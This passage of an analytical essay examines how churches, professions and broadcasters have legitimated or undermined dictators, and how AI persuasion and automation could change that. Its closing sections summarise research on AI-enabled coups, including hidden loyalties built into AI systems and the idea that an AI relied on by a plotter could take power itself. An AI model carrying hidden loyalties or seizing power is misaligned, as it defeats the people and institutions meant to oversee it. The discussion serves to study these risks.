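Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them, especially when the alternative was a human expert. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the AI less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. People may therefore rate an AI lower when researchers ask about it but still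 follow its advice.

An AI source sometimes has an advantage over a human one. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read a message against their own view, such as a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. Everyone read the same message, but those who thought an AI had produced it were more open to it, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side than those who thought a person had. They saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

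An opposition could use an AI to reach a ruler's supporters, who would dismiss the same points from an exile. This advantage depends on people thinking the AI has no side, so it would help the ruler less if they knew the AI was his.

American adults in one study found health advice more credible when it was attributed to a human nurse than to an AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 participants read advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Their average credibility ratings were 3.53 out of 5 for the human nurse's advice, 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much, with averages of 3.46 for intuitive advice and 3.12 for advice that was accurate but surprising.

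Participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent. Landrum and colleagues suggest that such people may accept AI because it is outside the medical hierarchy. But the correlation was weak, at 0.18, and they found none for ChatGPT, which is also outside that hierarchy. Most sceptics still rated the human nurse as more competent than the AI nurse. At an average level of scepticism, the human nurse led by 0.56 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of extra scepticism narrowed the lead by 0.22. At that rate, the lead disappears only at about 2.5 standard deviations above average scepticism, a level very few people reach.

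### Suspicion and disapproval

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT persuades people less when they suspect it of political bias. The study, run in December 2025 and January 2026, had 2,144 American participants, who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the opposing party's side. The strongest version of this message included a picture of Sam Altman, a founder of the company behind ChatGPT, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then argued against each participant's belief in a short conversation.

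Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the AI's effect by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had read the warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more.

This is compatible with the label experiment, because readers learn from the label what kind of author they are dealing with, and from the warning whose side the author may be on. A general message that chatbots have biases which their makers try to correct reduced the AI's persuasiveness less than a message about bias towards the other party. Listeners seem to want autonomy in a machine much as they want it in a bishop. But even with the strongest warning, the AI kept nearly three-quarters of its effect.

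Politics can damage human authority in a similar way. *Preaching Politics* reports a survey experiment with more than 12,000 Sunni Muslims in eleven Middle Eastern countries. Respondents thought clerics with ties to political issues or politically active religious movements had less religious authority, even when the respondents approved of the clerics' views. A cleric who speaks out against a ruler may therefore lose some of the authority that makes people listen to him.

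Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked whether people find it acceptable for a machine to approach them. They had 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain think of an issue that mattered to them, then imagine that a campaign with a different position wanted to talk to them about it. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade them.

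In an experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people judged contact by AI less acceptable than contact by a human, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind the AI, by about half a point in both countries, but were just as willing to take part in the conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people object because they can hold a human campaigner, but not an AI, socially accountable for what is said. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also cannot show whether disapproval would make the chatbot less persuasive, because nobody had an actual conversation.

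These penalties are more serious for a body that depends on its reputation than for a campaign that wants a vote next week. A bishops' conference that sent chatbots to its parishioners might persuade them but lose some of the respect it would need to persuade them again.

### What depends on the speaker

Listeners do not seem to need a human source for arguments or general facts. They can weigh an argument themselves. Participants in the label experiment could not check most of the facts as they read, but they judged them equally accurate under either label, so people accept some facts from a machine. Other people could look up and dispute those facts.

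Vouching for a particular event is different, because the listener has to trust that the speaker is in a position to know what happened and has reason to be honest. A chatbot could have passed on the Philippine election technicians' report, but listeners would then have had to trust both the technicians and the chatbot. None of these experiments tested whether people would believe a machine about a disputed event in which its owner had a stake.

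Whether people obey a moral command probably also depends on who gives it, though the evidence is thinner. In the closest experiments, in the temples and in Kabul, obeying cost people only a little money. Cardinal Sin asked people to stand between an army and its mutineers, and no researcher could ethically test whether they would do that for a machine. The robot's listeners gave somewhat less than the priest's, which suggests fewer people would obey a robot, but many still gave. A church could also issue the command in its own name and use the machine only to deliver it. Listeners would then be obeying the church, as they do when a parish priest reads out a bishop's letter.

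The clearest reason listeners need a human source is that a human can share their risk. A doctor who strikes against a dictator shows that she means what she says, and she also adds to the number of strikers, which matters to others who are waiting for enough people to join. A machine that calls for a strike does not add to that number. Sudanese protesters followed a schedule from leaders whose names they did not know, so a machine can still announce the time and place, but people have to turn up before others feel safe joining them.

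### Could an AI earn authority of its own?

A speaker can be informative without being able to suffer. The independent bishop in the earlier example was informative because he would denounce most stolen elections and few clean ones. An AI system that examined polling-station tallies and had the same record would deserve the same trust. It would need reliable tallies, which people like the Namfrel volunteers would still have to collect, and citizens would need to know that the ruler did not control the system.

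A record of contradicting the ruler could help show that a system is independent of him. Suppose a citizen thinks it equally likely that the system is independent or that the ruler secretly controls it. Suppose also that, in disputes where the truth later comes out, an independent system contradicts the ruler half the time and a controlled one a tenth of the time. If the system contradicts him in three such disputes in a row, the citizen should be about 99% sure it is independent, because an independent system would do this one time in eight and a controlled one only one time in a thousand.

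But a patient ruler can defeat this test. If he lets his system contradict him half the time on small matters, such as the price of bread, the same three contradictions leave the citizen's estimate at 50%. He can then use the system's reputation at election time. Only contradictions that seriously hurt him are good evidence, and those are rare.

Bishops can also build a reputation and then sell it, as Montesinos's bribes to Peruvian broadcasters suggest. This is easier to hide with a chatbot. Someone has to bribe or frighten a bishop in person, and his colleagues may notice. A chatbot's operator can change its instructions overnight, and its millions of users may go on trusting it because of answers it gave under the old ones. Outside inspectors could examine the instructions and publish their findings, but citizens would then have to trust the inspectors.

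Much of people's current trust in AI may also depend on its distance from politics. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's political bias, and American politicians of both parties have begun to accuse such systems of bias. An AI that declared an election stolen would give the ruler and his supporters an obvious reason to accuse it of bias. The Filipino bishops faced that accusation too, but they could point to their years of patience with Marcos, and a new AI system would have no such history.

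The company behind an AI could supply some of the accountability that the machine lacks, because it can lose customers or lawsuits and a government can block its service. If it let its chatbot denounce a stolen election in a country where it earned a lot of money, people there would have good reason to take the denunciation seriously, since the company would be risking that revenue. Its local employees would be the ones in danger of arrest.

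## What decided the outcomes, and what automation would change

In Chile in 1973, the Philippines in 1986 and Sudan in 2019, respected people turned against a ruler and he fell within a year. Each time, part of the armed forces turned against him too. In Poland in 1981, Chile in 1986 and Belarus in 2020, respected people also opposed the ruler, but the soldiers and police kept obeying him and he stayed in power.

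| Case | Autonomy | Channel to the public | Price the speakers paid | Who acted on their word | Regime's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1972–73: professional colleges | Fair, but their powers came from the state | Strikes, press, congresses | Little | Members who struck; officers who borrowed the colleges' phrases | Concessions, officers in the cabinet | Coup against Allende |
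| Poland, 1980–81: primates asking for calm | High | Pulpits; state television when it suited the Party | Some workers' trust | Few in 1980, more in 1981 | Broadcast the sermons | Solidarity legal in 1980, suppressed in 1981 |
| Poland, 1981–83: actors and broadcasters | Low for staff, higher for actors | Their absence from the screen | Income, careers | Theatre audiences | Uniformed newsreaders, old films, dismissals | Regime stayed |
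| Philippines, 1986: bishops | High | Pulpits, Radio Veritas | A wrecked transmitter; earlier raids and deportations | Crowds, then soldiers who would not attack them | Orders to clear the crowds | Marcos fled |
| Chile, 1986: Assembly of Civil Society | High after the 1981 reform | Leaflets, meetings, opposition press | Jail for 18 members | Strikers, but no soldiers | Arrests and charges | Pinochet stayed until he lost a plebiscite |
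| Sudan, 2018–19: professionals | High, partly through secrecy | Facebook, neighbourhood committees | Arrests, at least one doctor's death | Marchers, some junior soldiers, then generals | Tear gas, gunfire, arrests | Bashir fell; the army kept much of his power |
| Belarus, 2020: state broadcasters | Low | Interrupted programmes, independent media | Jobs; later prison for some | About 300 staff, but no police | Replacement crews | Lukashenko stayed |

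Autonomy alone does not explain who won. The Polish Church was as autonomous as the Filipino bishops, and Chile's professional colleges were more autonomous in 1986, when they failed, than in 1973. Sacrifice does not explain it either. The colleges risked little when they asked for a coup in 1973 and got one, while the leaders of the Assembly were jailed for a 1986 strike that failed to remove Pinochet.

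It is close to a truism that a ruler falls when his army abandons him. It is harder to explain why some armies do so, and how much bishops or doctors influence that decision.

### Slater's theory of communal elites

The political scientist Dan Slater's explanation starts decades before any uprising. Slater (2009), in *Revolutions, Crackdowns, and Quiescence*, compares seven Southeast Asian countries and argues that uprisings are more likely both to start and to succeed where "communal elites" are independent of the regime. These elites are a society's main holders of religious and nationalist authority, such as the king of Thailand, the leaders of the Philippine Church and the monks of Burma. Slater considers them pivotal, but regards their support as neither strictly necessary nor sufficient.

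Slater tries to explain why anyone joins a protest against a dictatorship, since protesters may be killed and people who stay home share the benefits if it succeeds. Someone who weighed only his own gains would let others go. Slater thinks religious and national feeling brings out the first protesters, and that more calculating people follow once the crowd is large. Clergy can also offer a fairly safe place to meet. Soldiers may hesitate to shoot clergy they revere, and if they do shoot, the outrage can bring out more protesters.

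Slater cites an ethnographer of Manila slum dwellers who found that a great many of those who went to EDSA said they would not have gone without Cardinal Sin's broadcast call and the presence of so many nuns and priests. He also cites a historian's account of Artemio Tadiar, a marine general ordered to disperse the crowd. Over the radio, Tadiar heard his uncle beg him to turn back, and then his bishop tell him that they were all Filipinos.

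Slater argues that the Church could play this part in the Philippines because of colonial rule. Spanish friars had converted most of the population, and American troops later crushed the nationalist organisations that might have become the Church's rivals. In Vietnam, by contrast, no single religion had political weight, and the Communist Party had itself led the wars for independence. In 1981 it abolished the main autonomous Buddhist organisation and set up a state-sponsored one. When Soviet aid dried up and prices soared around 1990, the party faced no organised challenge.

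Slater compares ten cases from the seven countries. Seven occurred during economic downturns, and of those, three ended in a successful uprising, three in a crackdown and one in no uprising at all. Stolen elections occurred in two cases, the Philippines and Burma, with opposite results. By contrast, communal elites mostly opposed the regime in all four successful uprisings and in none of the other six cases.

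The fit is striking, but ten cases are few, and Slater classified them knowing how they had ended. Autonomy also explains less than his theory implies. He describes Indonesia's communal elites as split between the regime and its opponents both in 1978, when protests failed, and in 1998, when President Suharto fell. Most of them took a different side in 1998 than in 1978, and people may choose sides partly by guessing who will win.

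His theory hardly covers doctors and lawyers, who led Sudan's uprisings without holding religious office. It may also understate how quickly a quiet country can change. In 2009 he listed Belarus among the places where rulers faced no significant organised challenge, and 11 years later hundreds of thousands of Belarusians protested.

Slater limits his theory to challengers. He argues that many authoritarian regimes have defeated their opponents after losing religious or nationalist authority, or without ever having had it, while few democratic movements have won without it. If he is right, an opposition needs church support more than a dictator does.

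### Burma's monks

Burma's army crushed two uprisings that Buddhist monks had joined. Both are in Slater's sample, so neither is an independent test of his theory, but they show how he explains failed uprisings.

Aung San, the hero of Burmese independence, had been a student leader before he founded an army, so students and soldiers both claimed to be his heirs. The army seized power in 1962. When students called a general strike on 8 August 1988, soldiers killed an estimated 1,000 to 3,000 people. About a million people marched in the capital, Rangoon, later that month. Many monks joined the movement, but the army stayed united and put it down in September. In 1990 the party of Aung San's daughter, Aung San Suu Kyi, won over 80% of the seats in parliament. The army ignored the result, and only small protests followed.

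In 2007 Burma's government removed fuel subsidies, which set off scattered demonstrations. They grew into a national movement after soldiers attacked monks protesting peacefully in Pakokku, a religious centre. Monks began to refuse alms from military families, which denied the givers religious merit and clearly withdrew legitimacy from the regime. About two weeks after the attack, guards let about 500 monks through the barricades around Suu Kyi's house to pray with her. On 24 September an estimated 150,000 people marched in Rangoon, including 30,000 to 50,000 monks. Within days soldiers were firing on crowds and raiding monasteries.

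The monks had autonomy, a devoted public and a readiness to suffer, yet the army held together. Slater attributes this to Burmese officers' belief that they were the guardians of the nation's independence, a belief that Marcos's officers had no history to support. He writes that revered people on both sides produced a symbolic "deadlock", and that the army won because it had the guns.

This may well be right, but it is difficult to test. Slater grants that fear of punishment could be enough to make a soldier fire, whatever he feels. Once an army can count as a communal elite, almost any regime whose army stays loyal can look deadlocked in hindsight. A fair test would have to measure how soldiers saw their mission before the shooting started.

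### Nicaragua's bishops

In Nicaragua, which is outside Slater's region, mass protests began in April 2018 after President Daniel Ortega's government cut pensions. The Catholic bishops mediated talks between the government and its opponents, and some priests sheltered protesters. When the bishops proposed early elections, Ortega accused them of backing a coup. Police and armed government supporters suppressed the protests over the following months, and more than 300 people died.

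Nicaragua's bishops were independent and widely heard, and an uprising took place, as Slater would expect, but it failed because the armed men obeyed orders. Ortega's Sandinista party had led the revolution that overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in 1979, and Slater observes that regimes born in national revolutions, such as Cuba's and Zimbabwe's, seem especially willing to use force.

Ortega then began destroying the Church's ability to speak. InfoVaticana's *Los obispos de Centroamérica a los sacerdotes expulsados de Nicaragua* (2026) cites the researcher Martha Patricia Molina, who counts more than 300 priests and members of religious orders whom the government has expelled, forced into exile or barred from returning since 2018. Freedom House, an American research group, counts at least 260 expulsions of religious figures. Four of the exiles are bishops, and two of them, Rolando Álvarez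 and Isidoro Mora, went from prison to Rome in January 2024. In 2026 the government banned the ordination of priests in four dioceses whose bishops are abroad, so those dioceses cannot replace the clergy they lose. The rights group Nicaragua Nunca Más, cited in Observador's *ONG alertam sobre perseguição a religiosos na Nicarágua* (2026), says the government has closed at least 1,341 religious organisations.

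In Nicaragua, a prayer can now lead to arrest. On 28 June 2026 Juan Abelardo Mata, an 80-year-old retired bishop, asked a congregation in Estelí to pray for the persecuted Church, and police detained him the next day. According to Agren's *US condemns detention of Nicaraguan bishop*, the interior ministry said on 4 July that he was at home "in perfect condition". Two weeks later, Käufer's *In Nicaragua wächst der Druck auf die Kirche* reported that he was apparently under house arrest.

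Nicaragua's government still fears a retired bishop eight years after it won, and the succession to Ortega may explain why. Ortega is in his eighties and rules with his wife, Rosario Murillo. Two foreign-policy analysts cited in Catholic Culture's *Analysts link persecution of Church in Nicaragua to regime’s succession strategy* think the persecution has become part of a plan for that succession. Przeworski counts a leader's approaching death among the signals to nervous insiders, so a ruling couple who expect it have good reason to remove beforehand anyone who could send another such signal.

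The regimes may have found other clergy to vouch for them. *Por qué los líderes evangélicos de Nicaragua*, in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, discusses evangelical leaders who have supported an end to elections, and whether the churches really back the dictatorship. Where the government closes religious bodies by the hundred, a pastor's praise is little better evidence of the churches' support than a paid editor's.

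### What the campaign data add

*Introducing the Anatomy of Resistance Campaigns (ARC) dataset* (Butcher, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2022) records 1,426 organisations that took part between 1990 and 2015 in African protests and rebellions seeking a major change in who governed or how. *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy* (Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite, 2022) uses these data to examine which kinds of organisation make democracy more likely.

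The study grouped religious bodies, professional associations and trade unions together because their members meet regularly at work or worship and the organisations do not normally seek office. For each country and year, it calculated what share of the organisations resisting the government belonged to this group, and compared that share with the country's score on a 0-to-1 democracy index two to three years later. It adjusted for many other influences, including the country's earlier score, economic growth, oil income, elections and the amount of protest.

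When half the resisting organisations belonged to the group, the later score averaged 0.054 higher than when none did. Pinckney and his co-authors argue that this small difference builds up, because each year's score influences the next, and that a country's civil society rating would have to rise by more than a third of its full range to have the same effect. All three types of organisation were positively associated with democracy when the researchers tested them separately. The association was significantly weaker for political parties, perhaps because a party that wins power has less reason to share it.

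Older and more independent organizations also seemed to help campaigns. A campaign whose religious, professional and union bodies were 15 years old scored 0.04 higher on average than one whose bodies were new. Ties between such bodies and a political party lowered the expected score by 0.016, and so did having leaders who had served in government. In Egypt in 2011, the unions that joined the revolution were new, while the large state-run federation stayed out.

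These results concern democracy after a campaign, so they are weak evidence of what makes a ruler fall. The association held even after the researchers accounted for whether a regime had ended that year, which suggests that churches and professions have more influence on what follows a dictator than on his removal. The data cover only organisations that took part in protests, strikes or fighting, so a bishops' conference that just issued a letter would not appear.

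There are exceptions to the average. Unions led a long campaign in Eswatini, but the country was about as autocratic in 2015 as in 1990. Based on their findings, Pinckney and colleagues were more hopeful about Sudan than about Algeria, where the main union federation had played little part in the protests. Sudan has since had a coup and a civil war. One bad forecast does not refute a statistical tendency, but it is a reason not to read much into a difference of 0.054.

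Researchers can now repeat the test elsewhere. *(Un)organized protest* (Vullers, Bakken and colleagues, 2026) extends the data to Latin America and the Caribbean, with 32,131 protest events and 2,583 organisations, and finds that formal organisations are more typical of events with over 1,000 participants. Its coverage ends in 2017, a year before the events in Nicaragua. *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) covers opposition movements from 1789 to 2019, including their social composition, and would include the Philippines and Poland. However, *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) finds that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001, so results from earlier decades may overstate the chances of today's movements.

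### Did they speak because the regime was failing?

A cautious bishop may wait to denounce a ruler until the ruler is already in trouble. The denunciation would then come before the ruler's fall without causing it.

Suppose there are 100 shaky regimes, half of which will fall, and 100 solid ones, a tenth of which will fall. Suppose also that what the bishops say makes no difference. The bishops denounce 60 of the shaky regimes and 10 of the solid ones. Of these 70, 31 fall, or 44%. Of the 130 they leave alone, 29 fall, or 22%. A researcher who could not tell shaky regimes from solid ones would find that denounced regimes fall twice as often, and might credit the bishops.

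Several of the cases partly fit this pattern, with institutions speaking out once the regime was already weak. The Filipino bishops condemned Marcos after a botched election and years of protest. Sudan's professionals called for Bashir to go only after crowds in Atbara had burned down his party's offices. The bias can also run the other way, since some people speak out when a regime is at its strongest because they can no longer stand to be silent. The Polish actors, for example, began their boycott when tanks were already in the streets.

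Pinckney and his co-authors admit that they cannot rule out the problem. They found that a hidden cause could explain away their result only if it predicted a country's democracy score about as well as the country's own earlier score does. They also doubt that churches and unions could foresee a transition better than politicians. Even without better foresight, though, a church's presence will predict success if parties protest whatever their chances and churches join only when the chances look good.

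Features that an organisation had before the crisis are more useful evidence, because the crisis cannot have caused them. The Philippine Church, for example, had been independent for decades by the time of Marcos's troubles in 1986. Likewise, a transition cannot affect whether an association had already existed for 15 years. This evidence is still not conclusive, since countries where old, independent organisations survive may be easier to democratise for other reasons.

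The order of events within a case can also help show whether a legitimator affected the outcome. Marcos still commanded most of the army when Sin went on the radio, so the cardinal was not simply joining the winners. The slum dwellers' accounts suggest that his call changed how many people came. There is similar evidence for the Sudanese professionals' march on army headquarters, but not for the Chilean colleges' part in the coup. Legitimators seem rarely to start a regime's crisis, but they sometimes bring enough people into the street to force soldiers to choose sides.

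### Fewer people to persuade

That influence depends on the ruler needing people who can refuse, such as the helicopter crews in Manila or the navy captain in Khartoum. Machines in their place would have followed orders unless someone had built them to refuse.

Automation would shorten Sharp's list of what a ruler needs from his subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens' interests partly because they depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. As AI takes over these roles, governments lose a practical reason to care what people want, and people lose the means to make them care. The paper suggests that this could happen through ordinary incentives, such as an agency's wish to save money, without anyone planning it and without any single leap in what AI can do. It also suggests that the loss of influence could eventually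 extend to humanity as a whole, including its rulers.

Oil-rich countries give a rough idea of what such a state might be like, though they still need human police. Pinckney and his co-authors adjusted for oil income because earlier research had found that these countries can better afford to suppress dissent and are less likely to become democracies.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how people could deliberately seize power if AI surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They observe that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", and they identify three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a few people could have sole access to the most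 powerful systems. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officers, and that even established democracies are at risk.

Automation could make a bishop's appeal to soldiers ineffective even if he were as respected as before. Suppose a ruler needs at least 61 of his 100 soldiers to keep order. If the bishop persuades 40 to refuse, the ruler has 60 left and falls. But if machines have replaced 70 of the soldiers, the ruler can keep order even if all the remaining 30 refuse.

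Automation would probably replace office and technical workers before soldiers. Software can more easily do the work of the Philippine election technicians and the Belarusian video engineers than that of a marine. The opposition would then lose witnesses as well as strikers. If software had both altered the Philippine returns and displayed the result, there might have been nobody in the room to notice a discrepancy.

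Automation would change less in countries where the security forces already obeyed the ruler. Burma's soldiers fired on monks, and Nicaragua's police kept obeying Ortega. A ruler with machines could count on the same obedience without first winning it through shared history, pay or fear.

### Whom a ruler would still need

A ruler of this kind would still depend on the people who run the machines. If there are five engineers and he needs at least three, then three refusals are enough to bring him down. Each engineer would matter far more than any soldier did, and each would have to guess what the other four would do. This is Przeworski's problem of the nervous insider on a smaller scale.

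But a ruler can easily watch five engineers and afford to pay them well. A sermon broadcast to millions is a poor way to reach so few people, though their families would hear it. The ruler could also hire foreigners who do not care what the local bishop thinks, as Lukashenko did for his control room. If Davidson and his co-authors are right about hidden loyalties, the engineers might not know whose orders their machines would follow in a crisis.

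A ruler who also got rid of the engineers would depend on the AI instead. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI, because he cannot easily use humans to keep it under control at the same time. He would therefore make it easier for the AI to take power itself. This gives a prudent ruler good reason to keep some human officials, but an ambitious one may accept the risk, as plotters have accepted the risk that their own troops would betray them.

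Developers could also build AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup, a safeguard that Davidson and his co-authors recommend. Such a system would need a way to recognise a lawful ruler. If it relied on courts and election officials, their decisions would still matter, and a plotter would have a strong reason to gain control of them first.

Replacing workers and soldiers with machines would take time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like Kulveit's, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Workers and soldiers who saw their replacements coming could interrupt it while the government still needed them. Churches, professions and media would have to speak up early, perhaps over a contract for police drones, before there was an obvious wrong to condemn. The Filipino bishops' failure in 2022 suggests how hard that would be.

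A ruler who no longer needs his own people may still want loans, weapons, computer chips for his machines or other such things from abroad. Foreign governments might then take over part of the audience's role. Foreign pressure helped bring Sudan's generals back to talks in 2019, but Nicaragua is a less hopeful example. The United States condemned Mata's detention, and in a letter of 25 November 2026 the Central American bishops called for religious freedom and asked dioceses abroad to take in the exiled priests. Four Nicaraguan bishops were still in exile.
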